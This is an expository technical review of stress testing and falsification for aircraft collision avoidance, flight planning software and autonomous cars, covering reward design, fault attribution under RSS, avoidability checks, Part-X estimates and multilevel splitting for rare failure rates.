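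Lee and colleagues ran searches from 2,700 starts with ACAS X under test and 2,700 with TCAS under test, using three hours of processor time per start, and kept the ten best runs from each search. With ACAS X under test, 28 of the 27,000 runs kept were near mid-air collisions that TCAS avoided. With TCAS under test, 39 were near mid-air collisions that ACAS X avoided. They find the difference reassuring because it agrees with earlier random simulations. The number of starts is a better basis for comparison, since several of the ten best runs from one search may be variants of the same encounter. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starts and the TCAS failures from 22. If failures were equally easy to find in both systems, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20.

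The examples also explain some of the differences between the systems. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advice around the time the aircraft crossed in altitude. Because the pilots responded with a delay, each response then brought the aircraft closer together.

Lee and colleagues also added a strong penalty to the reward for runs in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about that kind of failure and wanted to see others. The search then looked for the most likely failure that the team would find interesting, rather than the most likely failure overall.

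### Redefining distance for a flight planner

Some systems have no second vehicle from which to measure a distance. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints and winds into a detailed flight path of straight lines and arcs. The software reports a length for each arc, which should equal the arc's angle multiplied by its radius. A discrepancy of more than 10 feet counts as a failure. They define the "miss distance" as

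d = 100 × log(10 feet / largest discrepancy)

This is about 230 for a discrepancy of one foot, zero at 10 feet and −230 at 100 feet. Moss and colleagues chose the factor of 100 so that the log-likelihood, which has a similar range, would not dominate. The factor weights severity so heavily that a tenfold increase in the discrepancy compensates for a run being 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

They also changed the reward to log-likelihood minus d for a harmless run and 100 times that amount for a failure. The multiplication is meant to reward failures, but it penalizes them when the amount is negative. A log-likelihood of −200 is plausible for a route of 12 waypoints, given the spreads in their model. At that likelihood, a failure with a discrepancy of 500 feet gives +191, which becomes about +19,100. A failure with a discrepancy of 50 feet gives −39, which becomes −3,900. That is worse than the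 −430 for a harmless run with the same likelihood and a discrepancy of one foot. At this likelihood, the reward steers the search away from any failure with a discrepancy below about 74 feet.

Moss and colleagues ran each of four methods for 5,000 simulated flight plans between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the best samples so far, and they started it with waypoints close together.

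| Method | Failures | First failure at | Mean miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| random routes from a navigation database | 0 | none | 560 |
| random waypoints | 5 | 128 | 407 |
| cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 626 |
| adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 | −923 |

The redefined distance seems to have given little guidance before the first failure. For roughly the first 500 plans, the tree search behaved much like random sampling, and Moss and colleagues conclude that their miss distance is a noisy measure of the real distance to a failure. Results from the cross-entropy method also suggest this, since its plans were on average further from failure than random ones by this measure, but it found almost five times as many failures as random sampling did.

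Many failures occurred when two consecutive waypoints were identical, and some when they were only close (486 feet apart in one example). In most other plans the discrepancy is a small fraction of a foot. It is probably a poor indicator of whether two waypoints are about to coincide, which is the information a search would need.

Once the tree search had found a large failure, the reward kept the search near it. Moss and colleagues note that some of the 4,394 failures may differ only slightly, so they may not all be separate faults. They report that the failures were about 13 times as likely as those from random waypoints. That adds only 2.6 to the log-likelihood, while miss distances were in the hundreds, so the search appears to have gained far more reward from severity than from likelihood.

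The failures may also be unrepresentative, since the largest discrepancy among 5,000 plans built from real routes was about two inches. Moss and colleagues say engineers would have to simulate the full flight management system to learn whether the errors matter in flight.

### One path is not the range of failures

Koren and colleagues look for the most likely failure because it reveals a way the system can fail and sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failing run. That limit applies only to single runs, and one kind of failure can include many runs. Suppose the most likely failing run has a probability of one in a million, while another kind of failure has 10,000 variants, each with a probability of one in ten million. Together, those variants are a thousand times as likely as the single run, but even a perfect search would return the single run. Koren and colleagues also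 warn that the search can settle on a local optimum and needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. If it settles on a local optimum, other failing runs may be more likely than the one it returns.

Keeping the ten best runs from each search helps only a little if they are variants of one encounter. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the result of adaptive stress testing as the mode, or highest point, of the distribution of failures, and uses it as a starting point for sampling others. Lipkis and Agogino train a policy that chooses a disturbance for each situation, then draw some disturbances from the ordinary model and the rest from a copy of that model centred on the policy's choice. They can also estimate the failure probability by reweighting the samples. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous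 Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) develops the approach further.

Their reward also uses distance differently, crediting each step with the reduction in distance since the previous step. These reductions add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so for runs from the same start, the total depends only on the final distance. The search gets the information earlier, and distance still ranks complete runs in the same order.

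Lipkis and Agogino applied a learned policy to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, where a near collision means a separation of less than 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The policy produced failures 97% of the time. That figure measures how well the policy had learned to choose pilots' commands that cause near collisions, not how often they would happen in use. In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning searched this system much more effectively than tree search.

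Sampling around a learned policy can reveal variants of a failure, and sometimes several kinds of failure if the policy has learned more than one. It can still miss a kind that needs very different disturbances, because only samples from the ordinary model would reach it, and failures are rare in those samples.

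## Pedestrians who walk into a stopped car

A pedestrian can walk into a car that has already stopped. The ACAS X encounters had no equivalent, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and so both were always moving. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. In one experiment, the search returned only collisions in which a pedestrian walked into the stopped car.

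The car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic at a safe distance, and should brake for anyone crossing. At each step, the search picks six numbers for each pedestrian: two each for the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity. The search can therefore cause a failure by changing how the pedestrian moves or by adding error to the car's measurements.

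The reward has the general form described for aircraft, with these constants:

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| each step before the end | −M, where M measures how unusual the disturbance is |
| end of a run with a failure | 0 |
| end of a run without a failure | −10,000 − 1,000 × final distance between car and pedestrian |

A run that ends with the pedestrian 5 metres from the car loses 15,000 points. Fifty steps with an average M of 2 lose only 100 points, which the search can regain by bringing the pedestrian 10 centimetres closer to the car. Until the search finds a failure, the score therefore depends almost entirely on distance.

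M is the Mahalanobis distance, a proxy for the log-likelihood. If disturbances follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood falls with half the square of M. The reward penalizes one step with an M of 4 as much as four steps with an M of 1, although the four small disturbances are about 400 times as likely. It therefore penalizes single violent disturbances too little.

### Why all 25 failures were alike

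The experiment had two cars and two pedestrians. The lead car started 20 metres before the crosswalk at 11.1 metres per second, with the second car 17 metres behind it and slightly faster. The pedestrians started on opposite sides of the road and walked towards the middle. A run counted as a failure if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car. Corso and colleagues asked for up to 25 failures and got 25. In every one, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car.

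If the gap between the car and the pedestrian shrinks by a metre, the score improves by 1,000 points, whichever of them moved. The search controls the pedestrian directly, and at the highest acceleration it can choose, about 1 m/s², a pedestrian covers 4.5 metres from rest in three seconds. This is much easier than making the car close the same gap, because the search would have to feed the car misleading measurements while the driving model tries to brake. The reward also includes only the distance between car and pedestrian, so the search got no credit for bringing the two cars closer together. That may be part of the reason it found no collisions between them.

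The definition of failure has a separate fault, because it counts any approach within half a metre, whoever caused it. Changing only the score would not have removed these events. A pedestrian who reached a stopped car would still have ended the run with a reward of zero, and gentle walking adds only a small penalty through M, so such runs would still have ranked among the best failures.

Changing only the definition would not have been enough either. Suppose a collision counted only if the car was moving. A run that ended with a pedestrian half a metre from a stopped car would then lose 10,500 points, close to the best result possible without a failure. The search would keep returning to that harmless position.

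*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that placed other vehicles at random and let them drive at constant speed. All 1,109 accidents it produced were the other vehicles' fault. The method used no distance score, so a poor definition of failure can be enough to fill the results with useless accidents.

### Counting only the car's mistakes

The first repair uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. RSS defines one safe distance along the road and another across it. When two road users are closer than both distances, each must respond properly, for example by braking at least as hard as a set minimum. A road user who does this is not responsible for a collision that follows.

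For one car behind another, the safe distance along the road is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time. The rear car must then brake at b or harder, while the front car can brake at up to B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

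Corso and colleagues set both braking rates to 0.7 g, or 6.86 m/s², and the response time to zero, because their simulated car has no built-in delay. For a car doing 11.1 m/s towards something that isn't moving along the road, the safe distance is 11.1² / (2 × 6.86), or 9.0 metres. With a response time of one second and their other values unchanged, it would be 22.2 metres.

They redefined failure so that a collision counts only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. They also replaced distance in the score with the fraction of the run in which the car behaved improperly, assuming that a car that misbehaves more is closer to a collision. As printed, the formula subtracts more points when this fraction is higher, which would steer the search away from misbehaviour. This is probably a misprint, since it contradicts the stated aim.

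They tested this repair with a single pedestrian. For each reward, they trained a policy with reinforcement learning, drew 1,000 runs from it and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

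That example also shows a drawback of the repair. When walking pedestrians into the car no longer raises the score, the search more strongly favors corrupting the car's measurements. The car then breaks the rules, but an engineer still has to ask whether a real sensor would ever make such errors.

The results also depend on the choice of rules. In one collision from the original search, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it slowed and drove past. The car had no sideways speed, so RSS classified its behaviour as proper. But the collision happened at a crosswalk, where many traffic codes would require the car to give way. Corso and colleagues used only the RSS rules on distance, not those on priority, so their repaired search would discard this collision.

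*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for driving software, uses a different fault table. A stationary car is normally not at fault, but any contact with a vulnerable road user is the car's fault. If the second rule takes precedence, a pedestrian touching a stopped car counts as a failure of the car.

### Rewarding failures unlike those already found

The second repair rewards variety among failures, regardless of who is to blame. To measure the dissimilarity of two paths, it divides each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the central points of matching segments. Two paths of the same shape, two metres apart, have a dissimilarity of 2. Each failure receives a bonus proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far, instead of zero.

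Corso and colleagues ran this version on the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, for as many iterations as the original:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now point to possible faults in the driving policy, where none did before. Pedestrians still caused the other 15, as expected, because neither the definition of failure nor the distance term changed. The comparison uses one set of 25 failures for each reward, so another pair of searches might give a different split.

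The measure compares the shapes of paths on a map, not the causes of failures. Pedestrians who walk into a stopped car from several directions count as dissimilar, while two runs along the same path, one at half the speed of the other throughout, count as almost identical. The bonus can also outweigh likelihood, so the search may rank an unusual failure above a probable one. How often this happens depends on a constant that the tester chooses.

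Driving searches often find the same failures repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compares a search built around different traffic conflicts with AV-Fuzzer, an established tool guided by distance. The conflict-based search found 11 types of collision on average and AV-Fuzzer found 5, because AV-Fuzzer's score kept leading it back to the same near-collision. But searches can repeat themselves for other reasons. Li and colleagues report that DoppelTest, in which the driving software under test controls every vehicle, produced 52 accidents from 330 scenarios, only four of them distinct.

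Corso and colleagues tested the two repairs on different scenarios with different search algorithms, so their results don't show which works better. They left combining the repairs to future work.

### Removing the distance term

Koren and Kochenderfer did not use distance in two of their three crosswalk scenarios. In each, one car approaches at 25 miles per hour while one pedestrian tries to cross, and the run lasts five seconds. They compared deep reinforcement learning, Monte Carlo tree search and Go-Explore, an algorithm known for solving video games with very rare rewards.

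Go-Explore keeps a pool of moments it has reached. It picks one, replays the recorded disturbances that led there, and then explores from that point with random disturbances. It favours moments it has rarely visited and those with a high estimated reward. Koren and Kochenderfer identify each moment by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so that the search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state.

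| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance term | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's start, from the middle of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | found failures | none | none |
| Tree search | found failures | found failures | none |
| Go-Explore | found failures | found failures | found failures |

In the easy scenario, reinforcement learning found the most likely failure and Go-Explore did worst. In the medium scenario, tree search found more likely failures than Go-Explore did. Only Go-Explore could find failures when the scenario lasted 100 steps.

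Koren and Kochenderfer conclude that without a distance score, reinforcement learning quickly loses its ability to find failures. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the easy and medium scenarios also differ in where the pedestrian starts. They designed the easy scenario so that average disturbances lead to a collision, and a search could therefore succeed there with little help from the distance score. A fairer test would run the medium scenario with and without the score.

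They then added an improvement phase, the backward algorithm. It starts from a failure found by a search and trains a neural network to choose disturbances from the last step onwards. Then it moves the starting point back one step at a time until the network controls the whole run. This raised the likelihood of every failure they tried it on. In the easy scenario, it brought the results of tree search and reinforcement learning close to the best possible reward. Go-Explore's result also improved but stayed below what reinforcement learning had achieved without the extra phase. The improvement phase used batches ten times as large as the original searches, so some of the gain may have come from the extra simulation.

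Even with distance removed, a collision in the three scenarios still counts as a failure no matter who caused it, and the improvement phase searches only for more likely versions of that collision.

### Searching for broken rules

RSS can also guide a search directly. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) expresses the RSS rules for motorway driving in STL, so that a search can use the rules' robustness as its score. The test car shares a three-lane road with two other cars that manoeuvre at random. For comparison, the paper includes a simple collision rule that requires the cars to stay a fixed distance apart.

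| Search | Runs | Broke the collision rule | Broke an RSS rule | Broke both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1,000 | 594 | 229 | 210 |
| guided by the collision rule | 1,000 | 980 | 594 | 574 |
| guided by RSS | 350 | 300 | 58 | 57 |

Of the 594 random runs that broke the collision rule, 384 (65%) broke no RSS rule, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues would discard them as meaningless. They would also discard 406 (41%) of the 980 such runs from the collision-guided search.

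The RSS score guided the search badly. Only 17% of the runs in the RSS-guided search broke an RSS rule, compared with 23% of random runs and 59% of runs guided by the collision rule. The collision score, which is symmetric, found more of the car's own mistakes than the RSS score, which was designed to find them. The runs within a guided search resemble one another, so repeating the searches could give quite different percentages. Still, the RSS formula is prone to the scale problem because it combines distances, speeds and accelerations. The RSS-guided search also seems to have settled on one kind of mistake, too much forward acceleration. This was the worst breach in 35 of its 58 violations, compared with 33 of 229 in the random runs.

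The parameters also affect the filter. Hekmatnejad and colleagues required the rear car to brake at 4 m/s² but assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s², and they warn that their values may not be realistic. With those values and their response time of half a second, the formula above gives a safe distance of zero for two cars both doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), so one could follow the other almost bumper to bumper without breaking the distance rule. An engineer might therefore want to see some of the 384 runs they would discard.

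Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, replaced written rules with human judgement. People labelled moments of simulated motorway driving as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The search earned a reward for reaching moments predicted to be dangerous, and relied more on the distance to the car ahead when the network's predictions were less certain. The study used RSS only to check the results. In one of two starting situations, the median share of a failing run that was improper under RSS was 32%, compared with 21% when the search used distance alone. This approach needs no fault formula during the search, but it depends on what the labellers consider dangerous.

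### How many crashes were avoidable

Li and colleagues collected figures from several analyses of who caused the accidents in driving tests. Other vehicles caused 151 of 192 accidents found by AV-Fuzzer and 10 of 31 found by DriveFuzz, another search tool. In the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, 25 of 104 accidents could not be blamed on the test car. For searches that train the other vehicles by reinforcement learning, the share ranged from 6% to 37%. The figures can't be used to rank the tools because the judges and scenarios differed, but they show that a raw count of collisions can overstate the test car's failures several times over.

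A more uniform test is to replay the crash with a different driver. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep the other vehicle's path fixed and let a model of a careful, competent driver control the test car. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the original crash to the test car. They applied this test to their own generator, CARS, and to three others, using three driver models. The main one is the Fuzzy Safety Model from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

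| Generator | Avoidable, Fuzzy Safety Model | Avoidable, Japanese driver model | Avoidable, RSS | Time steps with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

CARS ranks first and STRIVE last whichever reference model is used, but the figure for Bezier-CAT more than doubles from RSS to the Japanese model. The reference drivers respond mainly by braking, so a crash that a careful driver would have avoided by steering can count as unavoidable. This probably contributes to the lower figure for CARS at roundabouts, which is 57.5% under the main model.

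The CARS reward formula has no term for blame. It rewards the attacking vehicle for approaching and hitting the test car, much as a distance score would. How the attacker can move seems to matter more. When Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker a simpler movement model, the avoidable share fell from 88.7% to 45.2%, and implausible motion rose from 0.04% to 27.4% of time steps. A closeness score can thus lead to useful failures if the other road users are limited to plausible behaviour.

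Simpler tests of avoidability can mislead. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. They calculate the stopping distance as v² / 13 + 1.5 metres and acknowledge that they chose these thresholds themselves. They compared their search, in which one language model proposes scenarios and another steps in when progress stalls, with two existing tools.

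| Search method | Avoidable at 60 mph | Avoidable at 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |

Slowing the test car by 20% shortens the required stopping distance from about 57 metres to 37, and the share of collisions classified as avoidable at least doubled for two of the three methods. Because the test takes the car's speed as given, it can classify a collision as unavoidable even when the car was driving too fast for the situation. It would also wrongly classify the collision with the stopped car at the crosswalk as avoidable, although the car had already done all it could by braking. The stopping distance for a stationary car is 1.5 metres, and a pedestrian who walks into its front at 1 m/s is 2 metres away two seconds before impact.

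*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) replays scenarios with an expert driver that has perfect perception. This removes crashes nobody could have prevented, but it can keep crashes that only a driver able to see through a parked van would avoid. However, *SaFeR* (2026) points out that if a generator's feasibility limits are too strict, its scenarios stop being challenging.

### Pedestrians who behave like people

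Most of this evidence concerns vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, counts 109 studies on the realism of scenarios and road users, only 12 of which cover pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Xiao and colleagues included no pedestrians in their tests and note that pedestrians would need their own rules on movement and responsibility.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, built realism into the pedestrian's behavior instead of the score. They used COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive traffic, decide and move, which its developers had checked against people in a driving and walking simulator. They used the model to generate 100 simulated pedestrians with different abilities. For each one, the search chose only how many seconds away the car was when the encounter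 began, from 6 to 18. The model then determined when the pedestrian crossed.

The score was post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Like distance, it is symmetric, so it doesn't show who was at fault. But the search could not steer a pedestrian into a stopped car, because it did not control the pedestrian's steps. Wang and colleagues counted intervals under 1.5 seconds as unsafe and found them only for some individuals and some timings.

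Those encounters are more believable than the 25 at the crosswalk, but the search can find only behaviour that the pedestrian model includes. It can't produce a child running after a ball, for example, if the model has no such child. CARLA's simple built-in controller drove the car in this search, and it doesn't actively give way, which may explain some of the short intervals. The pedestrian's decisions are also partly random, so the shortest of the 60 intervals simulated for each individual depends partly on luck.

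Rules meant to keep road users realistic can cause odd behaviour. *MARL-OT* (2025) asked people to rate the realism of the safety violations its search had found. Most ratings were high, but in one low-rated case a vehicle crept along in front of the test car and seemed to be blocking it on purpose. The log showed that two cars had crashed ahead of that vehicle, and a rule against hitting other vehicles had made it slow down.

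## Estimating failure rates from robustness scores

Even when every failure a search finds is real and the car's fault, the search doesn't show how often the car fails. In motorway tests by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, 59% of runs broke the collision rule with random inputs and 98% did with guided ones, although the car was the same.

To get a failure rate, a tester has to know how likely each input is and correct for the inputs that the search favoured. Random sampling from the right distribution needs no correction, but it is slow. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs. Two groups of methods use the graded score to reduce the number of runs. One fits a statistical model to the score and works out where in the input space the score falls below zero. The other, rare-event simulation, makes failures more common in the simulations and then corrects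 for the increase.

### How Part-X works

In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) ask what a tester can conclude when a search ends without a failure, a question that falsification tools leave open. Their algorithm, also called Part-X, estimates the falsification volume, the share of the permitted input space where robustness is negative. This share is a failure probability only if every permitted input is equally likely, which isn't true of the throttle and brake settings that drivers choose.

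Part-X begins with the whole input space as one region and repeats these steps:

1. It simulates inputs spread across each undecided region, then adds more where it expects to find a lower score.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores in each region. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness of an untested input from the tested inputs around it, with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from them.
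3. It estimates how low and how high robustness could plausibly be within the region. If even the high estimate is below zero, Part-X labels the region as violating. If even the low estimate is above zero, it labels the region as satisfying.
4. It cuts each undecided region in half along a randomly chosen input and starts again. It also keeps testing the labelled regions and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

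Fitting a separate model to each region helps when robustness jumps from one value to another, or when the failing inputs lie in several pockets. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that Part-X can also process tests that another tool has already run, without running any of its own. In principle, it could then use the skewed results of a guided search to estimate the share of inputs that fail.

One test of Part-X used a simulated F-16 autopilot that should pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of inputs led to failure, and random sampling estimated 0.0679%. Part-X's 95% interval was much narrower, at 0.0671% to 0.0702% compared with 0.055% to 0.081%. Part-X used at most 5,000 simulations per repetition. Random sampling used 250,000, apparently also per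 repetition, judging by the number of repetitions in which it found a failure.

The estimates were worse where failures were extremely rare. The table shows how many of the 50 repetitions found a failure and the estimated number of failures per million inputs.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X: found a failure | Part-X: estimate | Random: found a failure | Random: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
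| 2,338.0 | 35 | 4.9 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 4.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |

Part-X was clearly better at finding failures. But its estimate hardly fell as the failures disappeared, so at this scale the estimate probably reflects the model's remaining uncertainty more than any failing region. If random sampling used 250,000 simulations per repetition, it found no failures in 12.5 million simulations at 2,338.4 feet. In that case, the true share of failures at that altitude is probably below 0.24 per million, less than a tenth of Part-X's estimate. Part-X's intervals for all four altitudes start at zero, so they allow for a share that low.

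### Part-X's intervals in the contest

In 2026, Khandait and colleagues listed Part-X's 95% intervals for the contest's requirements. Like Part-X's other contest results, these intervals date back at least to 2022, when Ernst reported them. Both Ernst and Khandait's group declined to analyse the intervals in depth.

The random baseline offers a check. If random search needs 74 simulations on average to find a failure, about one input in 74 fails. The check is rough because Khandait and colleagues do not say how the baseline built its signals, and a different number of constant pieces would change the input space. All figures below are for the fixed input format.

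| Requirement | Random: simulations per failure | Failing share this implies | Part-X: 95% interval | Part-X: simulations to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | none in 15,000 | under 0.02% | 0 to 0.056% | 30.5 |
| AT2 | 18.8 | 5.3% | 11.6% to 27.7% | 6.5 |
| AT51 | 20.5 | 4.9% | 22.2% to 58.6% | 13.3 |
| AT52 | 74.1 | 1.35% | 0 to 0 | 66.5 |
| AT53 | 1.5 | 67% | 83.8% to 100% | 2.2 |
| AT54 | 47.9 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% | 85.0 |
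| AT6a | 156.6 | 0.64% | 5.75% to 19.4% | 153.7 |
| AT6b | 472.2 | 0.21% | 3.4% to 19.7% | 307.9 |
| AT6c | 326.8 | 0.31% | 4.3% to 19.8% | 334.4 |

The two methods agree on AT54, where the interval contains the random estimate, and on AT1. On most of the other requirements, they disagree by more than chance can explain. Each random estimate is based on ten failures, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even with an error that large, the failing share would be at least 0.6% for AT52, where the interval is zero, and at most about 1.1% for AT6a, where the interval starts at 5.75%.

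Part-X's own searches contradict these two intervals. It found a violation of AT52 in all ten runs, yet a tester who saw only the interval of 0 to 0 would conclude that no input breaks the requirement. The same is true of CCx, a requirement on the line of five cars. If 5.75% of inputs failed on AT6a, random search would need about 17 simulations on average to find a failure, but Part-X needed 153.7.

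The two errors may have related causes. On AT52 the score is flat because a gear is a whole number. When every test in a region has the same score, a Gaussian process predicts that score for the whole region with no uncertainty, and Part-X labels the region as satisfying. The estimate then misses any failures between the tests.

On AT6a, the score varies widely, and there are too few tests to model it accurately. It takes a dozen or more numbers to describe two inputs that can each change every five seconds. Part-X had at most 2,000 simulations and planned around 40 for each undecided region, which is enough for about 50 regions, or five or six rounds of halving. Most of the input space is therefore far from any test, and the model's predictions there are very uncertain.

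Under Ernst's definition of the falsification volume, an input counts as failing if a chosen quantile of its predicted robustness is below zero. Judging from the settings, this appears to be the 5% quantile. If the model predicts a robustness of 100 with a standard deviation of 70, that quantile is about −15, so the input counts in full as a failure even though its predicted chance of failing is only about 8%. Across a large space with few tests, this could easily produce a falsification volume estimate of 10%.

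The intervals are also narrower than they should be. In the F-16 experiment, Pedrielli and colleagues calculated them from the differences between repeated runs. If the contest's intervals were calculated the same way, an error shared by every run would not widen them, and ten runs that each estimated zero would give an interval of 0 to 0. Part-X's good results on the F-16 came from a problem with three inputs, where the score was altitude, which varies smoothly. Pedrielli and colleagues left problems with more inputs to future work.

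### Multiplying the steps towards a failure

Rare-event simulation suits systems with randomness during the run, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of other traffic. Multilevel splitting, one of its two main forms, breaks an unlikely failure into a series of more likely steps.

Suppose a car comes within 10 metres of a pedestrian in one run out of ten, and within 5 metres in one out of ten of those. Four more steps, each with the same chance, lead to a collision. The probability of a collision is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. To estimate it, a tester starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 come within 10 metres. The tester makes enough copies of those runs to have 1,000 again, starting each copy from the moment the original came within 10 metres and continuing it with fresh random events. The share of these that comes within 5 metres estimates the second factor, and the tester estimates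 the remaining factors in the same way.

Six stages take 6,000 runs, many of them partial, and under ideal conditions the estimate's typical error is about 25%. Plain random sampling with 6,000 runs would have a 0.6% chance of producing even one collision.

As *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains, the estimate varies least when all the steps are equally likely, but a tester rarely knows in advance where to put the levels. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses them as it goes. It replaces the run that stayed furthest from failure with a copy of another run, restarted from the point where that other run first got closer to failure than the discarded one ever did. With 1,000 runs, each replacement multiplies the estimate by 0.999, so it takes about 13,800 replacements to reach an estimate of one in a million.

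*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that the method is unbiased for any choice of score, even a poor one. The average of its estimates over enough runs would approach the true probability, but a single estimate can be far from it. Part-X is not guaranteed to be unbiased if its model of the score is wrong.

Splitting's estimate also depends on handling ties correctly. The same paper tested a version that discarded a fixed number of runs even when others had exactly the same score. For an event with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, that version reported 1.4 × 10⁻¹², almost a hundred times too low. Ties are normal when the score is flat, as AT52's is. A correct version discards all the tied runs together, and if no run did better, it stops and reports zero. Splitting is therefore no better than random sampling on such a requirement.

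According to *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021), the estimates vary least when the score is the committor function, which is the probability that a run in a given state will go on to fail. A pedestrian one metre from a parked car would score close to zero, and a pedestrian thirty metres ahead of a car with no brakes would score close to one. Anyone who knew the committor function would already know the failure rate, so in practice testers have to learn an approximation from simulation data or use a substitute such as distance.

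### Two routes to a collision

Distance is a risky substitute when a system can fail in more than one way. Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian by two routes:

- On route A, a chain of small errors brings the car steadily closer. This ends in a collision once in a million runs.
- On route B, a software fault that is present from the start makes the car swerve without warning. Until then, its distance from the pedestrian looks ordinary. This happens once in ten thousand runs.

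The true failure rate is 101 per million, almost all of it from route B. A tester uses splitting with 1,000 runs, guided by distance. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 runs has the fault. In that case no copy can have it either, because copies inherit the start of an earlier run. The tester then finds failures only through route A and estimates a rate of about one in a million, roughly 100 times too low.

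In the other 10% of cases, at least one of the starting runs has the fault. Each such run counts for a thousandth of the total, so the estimate is typically around one in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Over many repetitions, the low and high estimates average 101 per million, as the theorem guarantees, but hardly any single estimate is near that figure.

Repeating the method a few times is a weak safeguard, because there is a 37% chance that ten repetitions all miss route B. If they do, the tester will have ten estimates close to one in a million, and a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. Random sampling does better here. One repetition of adaptive splitting takes about 14,800 runs, counting the partial ones, and the same number of independent random runs would have a 77% chance of including a collision by route B.

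### How much the score mattered in a published test

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* includes an experiment with the same structure. A particle moves at random over a landscape with two hollows connected by an upper and a lower channel. The task is to estimate the probability that the particle reaches the second hollow before it falls back into the first. The experiment compared several scores, using 100 particles per repetition and millions of repetitions. The table shows two of the scores at the highest of three temperatures. The percentages exclude repetitions that returned zero.

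| | Score: distance from the first hollow | Score: horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Only the upper channel | 45% of repetitions | 0.08% |
| Only the lower channel | 52% | 98% |
| Both channels | 3% | 2% |
| Average estimate, upper only | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average estimate, lower only | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
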